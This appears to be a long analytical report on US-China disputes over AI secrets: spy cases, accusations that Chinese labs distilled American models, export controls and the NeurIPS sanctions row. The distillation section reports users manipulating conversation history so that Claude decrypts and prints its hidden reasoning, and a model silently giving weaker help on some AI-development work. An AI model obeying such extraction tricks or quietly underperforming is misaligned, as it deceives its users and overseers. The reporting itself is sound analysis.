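In September 2025 British prosecutors dropped their case against Christopher Cash, who had advised members of Parliament on China, and Christopher Berry, a teacher. Both had consistently denied spying for China. The director of public prosecutions said the government had not provided enough evidence that China was a "threat to national security", according to Chatham House's *China spy case shows the UK must do more* (2025).

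That evidence mattered because prosecutors had charged the men under the Official Secrets Act 1911, which covers information useful to "an enemy". The courts had interpreted "enemy" to mean a country that threatened national security at the time of the offence. The case therefore collapsed before a jury could consider what the two men had done. Prosecutors no longer face this obstacle for recent conduct, because the National Security Act 2023 replaced the old offence and does not use the word "enemy".

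German prosecutors had more success that month. A court in Dresden convicted Jian G., a former aide to the far-right member of the European Parliament Maximilian Krah, of working for a Chinese intelligence service and sentenced him to four years and nine months in prison. He had gathered internal European Parliament documents, among other things. The court found that Chinese spying had taken place in Europe, but the case, like the London one, mainly concerned politics and provides no evidence about AI theft.

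### China's claims by the same standard

China has not put any of the American hackers it accuses on trial, so its claims depend on technical reports and official statements. The most specific claim from 2023 came from its virus response centre, which said it had found the American spyware SecondDate in attacks on Northwestern Polytechnical University. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden mention SecondDate, which is good independent evidence that the NSA had it. However, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put a collection of NSA hacking tools online in 2016, including SecondDate, so other hackers could use it from then on. The centre may well have identified the program correctly, but it would need other evidence to show who had installed it, especially for attacks after 2016.

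In December 2024 China made an accusation closer to the American ones, saying it had dealt with two US cyberattacks since May 2023 meant to steal trade secrets from Chinese technology companies. China did not name the agency responsible, according to Chen, Master and Lee in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents*.

In April 2025, police in Harbin put three alleged NSA agents, Katheryn A. Wilson, Robert J. Snelling and Stephen W. Johnson, on a wanted list, accusing them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games that February. The state news agency Xinhua reported that the three had also taken part in attacks on Huawei. It said the NSA had targeted athletes' personal data and energy, transport and defence research organisations in the surrounding province, and was "suspected of activating" backdoors already installed in Microsoft Windows.

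The police also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of involvement. Xinhua did not specify what either university had done, so a Chinese scientist with a colleague at one of them has no specific claim to check. The US embassy did not respond to Chen and colleagues.

The United States had announced indictments of alleged Chinese hackers a month earlier. Those cases may never reach a jury either, because China does not extradite its citizens. But an American indictment normally sets out specific acts and dates, which prosecutors must be ready to defend if a defendant is caught. The Harbin police also named three people, but Xinhua's report gave little to connect them to the attacks. An outside analyst could not tell from it whether the police had the right people, or whether the three exist under those names.

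The accusation about Nvidia's chips should have been the easiest to prove. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or "kill switches".

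The worry had some basis, since members of the US Congress were proposing that exported AI chips be able to verify their location. But a bill in Congress is not evidence that chips already on sale contained a hidden function. The regulator published no test results with its accusation, even though Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H20s and engineers could have examined them. This is harder to excuse than the lack of data in the hacking cases, where a victim may have good reasons to keep its network records secret.

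### Why court cases and official warnings give different pictures

American politicians and experts argued over the scale of the problem on 25 June 2026 at a hearing of the House Select Committee on China. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that a long campaign to steal commercial and technological secrets had been "instrumental" in China's economic and military rise. John Yang, the president of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". According to Magnier, critics agreed that the United States must curb Beijing's efforts to acquire secrets, but argued that broad measures against students, researchers of Chinese descent and private Chinese companies would make the country less secure.

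Shedd reasonably argues that convictions alone are a poor measure of spying. Chatham House calls prosecution a last resort, because the standard of proof is high and a trial can expose how an intelligence service got its information. Companies also miss thefts. Google's software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, yet the company found most of Ding's copying only after an outsider contacted it. Ding had advertised the technology on a stage in Beijing, and a more careful thief might have escaped notice.

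Counts of publicly reported cases include more incidents, but a rise in them may reflect more openness about spying as well as more spying. The *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists hacks as well as prosecutions. It cautions that the numbers vary partly because the problem attracted more attention and American officials became more willing to name China after 2007.

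Warnings can also go beyond the evidence. When the jury convicted Ding, a senior FBI official said in a Department of Justice statement that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later the judge found that prosecutors had not proved even the lesser claim that he knew or intended the government would benefit. Shedd's list of methods included hacking and human spies, but also "academic collaboration" and "commercial investments". The last two can serve as cover for theft but are usually legal, so a total that includes them will be much larger than the amount stolen.

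Officials' statistics can also mislead. In 2020 the Justice Department said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that around 60% of its trade-secret cases had some link to China. The lawyer Andrew Kim studied cases from 1996 to 2020 for the Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans. He found that slightly fewer than half of the people charged had allegedly taken secrets for China's benefit, MIT Technology Review reported. These figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because the department's 80% covers only economic espionage, the narrower crime, and Kim counted defendants over a much longer period. But they are all based on what prosecutors alleged, including in cases they later lost.

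## Is training on a rival's model outputs theft?

Linwei Ding copied files that Google kept secret, whereas the largest American accusations of 2026 are that Chinese AI companies distilled American models. The companies allegedly trained their own models on the American models' answers to millions of questions, often using fake accounts to get them.

### What distillation copies

The developer of the weaker model, the "student", writes many prompts that require a particular skill, such as repairing software. A program sends them to a stronger model, the "teacher", and saves the answers. The developer discards the poor answers and trains the student on the rest, gradually adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did. With enough varied examples, the student improves even on prompts it was not trained on. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts,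 or produce thousands of practice tasks for the student to solve by trial and error.

None of this gives the student's developer the teacher's weights, source code or training data. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a fairly capable model to start from. But the student can pick up a skill without its developer working out how to create that skill from scratch.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and distillers want this reasoning most. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, measured how useful it is with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained only on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, according to Xu (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. The difference shows how much hiding the full reasoning lowers a student's score,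 but the student's total gain depends on its score before training.

The accusers accept that distillation is a normal research method. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese laboratories, called distillation "widely used and legitimate" and noted that AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. American security agencies also recognise it as a useful technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that some prominent early research on reasoning models built on Google's Gemini. The dispute is therefore about whether the accused companies had permission and how they got access.

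### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for just over 150,000, or about 1% of the total. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step and to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

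Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the laboratories had gained access through resellers, who spread requests across many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Lawfare reports that users of this grey market include professors, students, software workers and hobbyists. A request from a Chinese reseller is therefore not by itself evidence of distillation.

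Anthropic based its accusation on patterns in the requests and on technical records, which it said led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. This is more detail than most official spying claims provide, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check who sent the requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, since it supports export controls and cited the campaigns as a reason to keep them. OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits and systematically collected its models' answers, according to Just Security.

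The US government took up the accusation in April. A White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, and the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", as reported in PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the administration would share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies and help them develop defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

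In advisory AA26-251A, issued on 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The alleged targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware. The advisory was more specific than the April memo. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that it set out which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

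The Chinese embassy called the American complaints a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress" in AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's own scientific strength, rejected "unfounded accusations" and said the two countries should cooperate more on AI, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Neither statement addressed the fake accounts or the number of requests.

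### Contract, trade secrets and copyright

Breach of contract fits the alleged conduct best. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and in its February post the company complained of violations of its terms and regional restrictions. It called the distillation "illicit" but did not use the word "theft". Anthropic can close accounts or sue, although an American judgment may be hard to enforce against a company in China. Giving a false identity to open an account may also be fraud, but that offence would concern how the customer got access and would not make the answers stolen property.

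Accusers would find it harder to make their case under trade-secret law. Answers that a company sells to any paying customer are hardly secret, and a Chinese company could argue that it had only reverse engineered the model.

The American companies have two good replies. The first is that some of what the distillers took was hidden. Anthropic encrypts Claude's reasoning before sending it to programs that use the model. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some users manipulated earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude decrypt and print the reasoning. Encryption looks very much like the "reasonable measures" the law expects from the owner of a secret.

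The other reply is that the outputs may have been obtained by improper means. American law lists misrepresentation among the improper ways of getting a trade secret, so a company that used false identities would find it harder to claim lawful reverse engineering. Scale may matter too. In the Compulife case of 2020, a rival had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website. A federal appeals court held that taking so many was not automatically lawful just because anyone could look up a single quote. A judge might reason the same way about millions of chatbot answers, although an insurance database is easier to define as property than a model's general ability.

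Proof of trade-secret theft alone would not establish economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding. Economic espionage also requires proof that the companies meant to benefit the Chinese state or knew that they would, and Beijing's likely awareness of the campaigns does not prove either.

Copyright is the accusers' weakest legal argument. It protects the wording of a text, not the skill or method behind it. American law also requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so an answer that a model wrote by itself may have no copyright owner. The argument is also awkward for American AI companies because they trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, though he did not excuse its library of pirated copies.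 A Chinese developer could use the same defence. Anthropic could answer that its users, unlike a bookshop's customers, agree to terms forbidding such training, but that would be a claim under contract law.

"Theft" is therefore a poor description of collecting a model's ordinary answers, even on a huge scale and through fake accounts, but it may be a fair description of extracting encrypted reasoning if a court accepts that the reasoning is a trade secret.

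### How much do Chinese companies gain?

The three agencies said distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' model development. If so, much of China's recent progress depends on American models. Just Security makes the more modest claim that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

The published numbers measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved as a result. Developers usually train a large model on trillions of tokens of text before they teach it particular skills, so billions of tokens of distilled answers would be a small part of the total. But a small amount of good material can make a large difference in the later stages, when a model learns to write software or use tools. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges could plausibly have helped its models a good deal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are unlikely to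 explain its success, although it may have collected much more from other American models.

Better defences offer a rough test of whether distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that new methods had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%. If Chinese development does depend mainly on distillation, some companies' progress should soon slow.

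Safeguards against distillation may already have helped delay one Chinese model. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but did not. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on these safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and said that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Moonshot worried mainly about computing power. It expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad.

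This evidence is early, and the part about distillation comes from a single unnamed person. It suggests that distillation saves Chinese companies time and money but does not replace chips or their own engineering. The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' work goes further than the public evidence.

### Sanctions threatened, chips restricted

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). After the September advisory, he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations, which restrict exports to a company, would be "on the table" for covert, large-scale distillation. But he limited the threat to campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", which leaves open where that line is.

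The administration had already shown some reluctance to act. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2025 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but officials held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October 2026 the government had not listed any Chinese developer of open models over distillation. David Sacks, an influential adviser on AI, had suggested that companies' own defences might make government action less necessary.

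In November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to its export blacklist, along with six companies linked to the data-centre operator Megaspeed. The department cited the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule could also slow distillation, since a company needs chips to train the student model.

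Zhou reports that a provision in the US Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using a range of Chinese models and anything substantially derived from them, including by distillation. An American laboratory that trained a model on a Chinese model's answers could therefore lose military customers even if the Chinese developer had allowed the training.

### Tighter access for researchers

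Companies have to tell distillers apart from ordinary users, though both may send thousands of similar prompts. A scientist testing a model's reliability, for example, can look a lot like a distiller. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared telling them apart to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (WYSU, 2026).

In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes because distillers had often used them as cover. It later limited what programmers can do with Claude's reasoning. On several models, accounts opened since 31 August 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation and keep the reasoning that followed. The limit covers every account on the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses, and researchers can still make them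 if they let the system discard the reasoning. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it again. On those models, two universities with unlinked accounts cannot share a conversation with its reasoning intact.

Anthropic also runs software that blocks suspected attempts to extract reasoning. Xu reports that it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests, but since 24 September customers have had to pay for blocked requests too.

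A restriction that users cannot see is worse for research than an open refusal, because a scientist may unknowingly measure a deliberately weakened model. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would silently give less effective help with some work on developing advanced AI models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic (announcement quoted in Willison, 2026). The restriction was separate from the model's distillation safeguard, which notified users when it was triggered. Anthropic soon apologised and made the restriction visible, as WinBuzzer's *Anthropic makes Claude Fable guardrails visible* (2026) reported.

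Professors and students in China who reach Claude through resellers break the same regional restrictions as the distillers, and they lose access when Anthropic shuts the accounts down. If a Chinese and an American team want to study Claude together, the American team may therefore have to run all the experiments.

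## How do export controls and sanctions lists reach AI research?

A researcher who breaks the restrictions in Anthropic's terms mostly risks losing an account, but wilfully violating American export controls or sanctions is a crime that can bring up to 20 years in prison. These laws limit which chips a Chinese laboratory can buy and what an American colleague may show its staff, and they can stop a conference from reviewing its papers.

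### The limits on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. On 7 October 2022 it began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule applied to chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. BIS scored calculating speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. Its links to other chips carried 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the threshold for data exchange.

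Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast but had slower links. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by dropping the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone brought a chip under the rule. It also limited performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, because buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they wanted the chips delivered. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 for densely packed chips.

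The US has since both loosened and tightened its controls. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented that summer. In January 2026 BIS said it would consider some more powerful chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. These included Nvidia's H200, which scores almost 16,000. The November rule on data centres abroad then tightened the controls again.

None of these rules has a general exemption for academic work. A Chinese university that wants restricted chips for a study of machine translation needs a licensed supplier, just as a company does. The 2022 rule also required American citizens and permanent residents, wherever they lived, to get a licence to support the making of advanced chips at certain Chinese factories.

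### When showing someone code is an export

The regulations also cover "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Under the definition reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, technology or source code is "released" when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals it, or learns of it in conversation or writing, in the United States or abroad.

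Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. For example, a professor in Boston who shows controlled source code to a Chinese doctoral student has exported it to China, unless the student is a US permanent resident. Letting the student run a program on a restricted chip is not normally a release, because running the program does not reveal how to build the chip.

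Most academic AI research avoids these restrictions through the fundamental research exclusion. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes from the regulations technology or software that comes out of such research "and is intended to be published". The chip controls did not change this sentence, which appears in both the January 2023 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, three months after the first chip rule, and the January 2025 version.

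The exclusion covers what the research produces. Under a note to the rule, it does not cover controlled technology or software supplied to conduct the research. It also does not cover equipment, so a professor cannot rely on the exclusion to send a restricted chip to Shanghai, even if the results will be public.

Researchers can also lose the exclusion. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no restrictions on publication or access. It does not apply if a sponsor must approve publication or if the team has agreed to limits on its members' citizenship. A university that agrees to keep Chinese students off a project to please a cautious sponsor may therefore bring the project under the rules it hoped to avoid.

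### What the lists forbid

The Entity List is part of the same export regulations, so it restricts items. For most organisations on it, a supplier needs a licence to send anything the regulations cover, including ordinary software that other Chinese buyers can get freely. The list does not stop an American from talking to the organisation's staff, paying them or writing a paper with them. Huawei has been on it since 2019, and BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2025. According to The Wire China (2025), the academy's listing was likely to hinder joint work on AI's risks.

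The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the SDN list under a different body of law. OFAC freezes the American assets of everyone on the list, and Americans may not provide them with services, even free of charge.

OFAC also keeps milder lists, including one of companies it considers part of China's "military-industrial complex", such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on a technology blog, notes that this list bars Americans only from trading the companies' securities.

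| List | Kept by | What Americans may not do | Papers by the organisation's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Send it items covered by the export regulations without a licence | A conference may review and publish them |
| SDN list | Treasury Department | Deal with it at all, in most cases | NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, refuses them, but no court has ruled on whether it must |
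| Chinese military-industrial list | Treasury Department | Trade its securities | A conference may review and publish them |

### A joint paper, step by step

Suppose a professor in Michigan and a computer scientist at a Chinese university plan a paper on training language models more cheaply. They intend to publish all of it, including the code.

Researchers' discussions and drafts need no export licence. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) treats material as published once researchers submit it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of open conferences, if they intend it to become public. This applies even if every journal rejects the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Encryption code is an exception and has its own rules.

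Now suppose a chip company lends the professor some controlled source code that would speed up the experiments, on condition that she keeps it secret. The code did not come out of her research and nobody intends to publish it, so the exclusion does not cover it. If controls on that code apply to China, she needs a licence to email it to her co-author, to show it to him when he visits Michigan, or to show it to a Chinese student in her own group. The simplest solution is to run that part of the work herself and send him only the results they plan to publish. She would face the same problem with her own code if she held some of it back for a start-up.

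Her co-author may also want to run experiments on her university's restricted chips from his office in China. Sending him the chips would require a licence. Letting him log in moves no hardware, and the Commerce Department has generally treated remote computing as a service, which the export regulations do not control in the same way. However, in May 2025 the department warned that providers may need a licence if they know a customer based in China will use the computing power to train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The rule of November 2026 adds restrictions on Chinese companies, so the professor should be more careful if her co-author works for one. She must also check what else his password gives him access to. If it lets him read the borrowed code, giving him the password needs the same authorisation as sending him the code.

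Finally, if he takes a job at Huawei, the two can still write the paper, because the Entity List does not cover results that fall outside the export regulations. But the professor can no longer send him commercial software or laboratory equipment without checking whether a licence is required, even if his old university could have received the same item without one.

If a university researcher's co-author joined an organisation on the Treasury's SDN list, the fundamental research exclusion would not protect her, because it is an exception to the Commerce Department's rules and the Treasury's ban on services is separate. Her university would have to decide whether helping with his experiments or editing his half of the paper counted as a service. Sanctions law exempts "informational materials", but lawyers have usually read this exemption as covering finished works more readily than help in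 creating them.

The law thus permits a good deal of joint AI research. To find out what is allowed, someone has to classify the code, identify the co-author's employer and read several sets of rules, and an anxious administrator can avoid that work by refusing the collaboration.

### The conference that barred too many people

The organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) publicly made a mistake of this kind. AI researchers build careers on papers accepted there. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found from the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 that China has become the conference's largest contributor. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts 12,046 authorships from China and 9,058 from the United States at the 2025 meeting.

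The foundation that runs the conference is an American non-profit, so it must obey American sanctions wherever the conference takes place. On 23 March 2026 it published a handbook for that year's authors. It said there that the law prohibited providing "services", including peer review and publishing, to people representing sanctioned institutions, so it was "unable to accept or publish submissions from these institutions". It linked to a government search tool in which Huawei and SMIC appear.

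The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March by calling on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, which Chinese universities use to judge their staff.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a much larger body with ties to the government, acted on 27 March. It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS and redirected the money to other conferences. Researchers applying to its programmes could no longer list a 2026 NeurIPS paper as one of their representative works. Zhan (詹, 2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, reports that CAST would still recognise a paper's academic influence if a Chinese learned society had assessed it. CAST accused the organisers of bringing "political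 hegemony" into academic exchange, according to Tang (2026), in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

Researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, refused to review papers that year, although no sanctions affected her. According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026), the American neuroscientist Anthony Zador said the rule as first written would have been "pointless and self-destructive".

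The organisers backed down on 27 March, four days after publishing the rule. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, in a statement still on its home page, for linking to a tool that covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the conference had to follow. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers and said it had never meant to go beyond its legal obligations.

### Which list did NeurIPS mean?

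News reports disagreed about which lists applied. Yicai Global (2026) said the conference had excluded institutions on the Entity List. Wired's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026) said the linked database combined the Entity List with a list of companies allegedly tied to China's military, and that the rule would have affected Tencent as well as Huawei. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) said Huawei, SenseTime and several other companies were on the SDN list.

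NeurIPS's corrected rule, *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and anyone the organisers reasonably believe represents or is affiliated with one. Under it, the conference will consider papers from institutions in OFAC's "Non-SDN" category, which includes Huawei and SMIC. Caixin's summary was therefore wrong.

According to The Transmitter, the original link led to OFAC's search tool. That tool covers the Treasury's lists, including the milder ones, but not the Commerce Department's Entity List. Reporters probably confused the lists because many Chinese companies appear on both the Entity List and the Treasury's military-industrial list. Being on the Entity List would not have been a reason to refuse a paper anyway.

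It is less clear whether the law requires even the narrower ban. In 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have made journals seek permission to edit papers from countries under embargo. In a 2024 settlement it accepted that letting sanctioned people speak at a public conference was not necessarily a forbidden service, but it attached conditions such as no payments and no technical assistance. Peer review falls somewhere between a speech and technical assistance, because reviewers often tell authors how to improve an experiment. NeurIPS says its policy matches those of other scientific bodies, including the two largest computing and engineering societies. A foundation that could face criminal penalties has reason to be cautious, but readers of its first handbook could not tell which rules the law required and which the foundation had added as a precaution.

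The new wording leaves a practical difficulty because the page does not define "affiliated with", which could mean an employee, a part-time adviser or a student with a scholarship. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department, a small but unfortunate error in a legal notice that replaced a mistaken one.

### Huawei's reviewers in 2019

In May 2019, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based society that publishes a large share of the world's engineering journals, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing or editing papers, though they could still submit their own. The US Commerce Department had recently put the company on the Entity List. Chinese scientists protested, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with one of the IEEE's societies. The IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the department clarified that export controls did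 not prevent Huawei's staff from taking part in peer review.

Both organisations read American rules too broadly and backed down after protests from China. The IEEE could rely on an answer from the regulator, whereas NeurIPS corrected its own reading of the law. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* therefore considers the 2026 settlement more fragile, since the foundation's lawyers could change their minds if OFAC became stricter.

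China also had more influence by 2026. NeurIPS 2025 relied on more than 20,000 reviewers, many of them Chinese or trained in China, and organisers cannot easily replace reviewers who refuse to serve. It is hard to say how much the boycott mattered compared with the protests elsewhere and the legal error. The boycott probably did more to speed up the correction than to shape it, because NeurIPS kept the part of the rule it believed the law required.

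### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

CAST kept its measures in place after the apology, so some Chinese scientists hesitated to submit. One who had held a senior reviewing role at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his colleagues would not submit, because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" at home. Another, who had collaborators in several countries and companies, each with different constraints, had not decided whether to submit.

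The conference opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026, so there are no attendance figures yet, but the available signs do not suggest a collapse. Organisers proposed 477 workshops, many more than the year before, although NeurIPS (2026) did not break the figure down by country. People from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group helped organise the conference.

Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is one of the invited speakers in Sydney. He is the first person employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute to give an invited talk at the main venue, according to a review of past programmes in 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). This shows that the organisers wanted a prominent Chinese speaker and that he felt able to accept, but it is weak evidence about junior researchers whose next grant may depend on CAST.

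The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence offers a rough comparison with NeurIPS. The CCF had recently downgraded it from an A to a B in its rankings, but Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to the 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60% of the total, according to *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* from the technology site 雷峰网. A lower ranking is much milder than a boycott, so Chinese submissions to NeurIPS may have fallen even though these held up. Travel was the bigger obstacle at Bremen. China had the most registered participants, 669, but far fewer seemed to attend, and a senior organiser blamed strict visa officers at the consulate in Guangzhou.

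In the weeks after the apology, the dispute prompted CAST and other Chinese national bodies to ask the organisers of domestic AI conferences how these could become more competitive, a Chinese scientist involved in one of the conferences told The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

### Export controls on an American model

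On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American developer, to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6.

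An executive order that month had asked for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the administration has a licensing system in practice. The Anthropic case supports this, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its main products for 19 days is unlikely to treat a request from the same department as optional.

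The case showed that export controls can interrupt research that has nothing to do with China. A team halfway through testing a withdrawn model has to wait or start again with another one. The fundamental research exclusion protects the team's findings, but it does not entitle the team to use a company's unpublished model. Research on openly released models is less likely to be interrupted, because software that anyone can download generally counts as published and falls outside the export regulations. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so controls on American models may push some scientists towards Chinese ones.

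### Do the controls protect a lead?

Supporters of the chip controls argue that computing power is easier to withhold than published methods or engineers' know-how, because only a few companies can make the best chips. Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot's worry about losing access to chips abroad also supports the argument.

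Critics reply that scarcity makes theft and smuggling more profitable. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Workers had relabelled some of the chips to hide what they were. The same day, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. Buyers who expect the rules to loosen may wait, but they can still get chips immediately and without conditions from smugglers.

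The evidence that controls cause the theft of AI secrets is weaker. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about five months before the first AI chip controls. The controls may have made the files more valuable, but they cannot explain why he started. The theft of DuPont's pigment process happened even earlier.

Critics have a stronger case when they say that controls encourage China to build its own technology. Beijing already had this ambition before the controls, and set up a large national fund for chipmaking in 2014. But Chinese technology companies had mostly preferred Nvidia's chips, and only after 2022 did they have a strong commercial reason to support domestic suppliers. Chinese engineers also learned to get more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version with slower links that Nvidia made for China, and published the techniques it used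 to compensate.

The controls may still work even if they force China to build its own chips. China could remain years behind while it does so, and supporters hope to gain that time. But the United States loses sales and influence, and it will have less to withhold if the Chinese chips become good enough.

The same argument does not support a ban like the first NeurIPS rule. That rule would not have kept a chip or a secret method from Huawei, since the papers were Huawei's own and the company wanted to publish them. American researchers would have lost the chance to read and question that work at the conference. Paul Triolo, a consultant on US-China relations, told Wired that attracting Chinese researchers to NeurIPS serves American interests.

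## What do Western governments require of universities and researchers?

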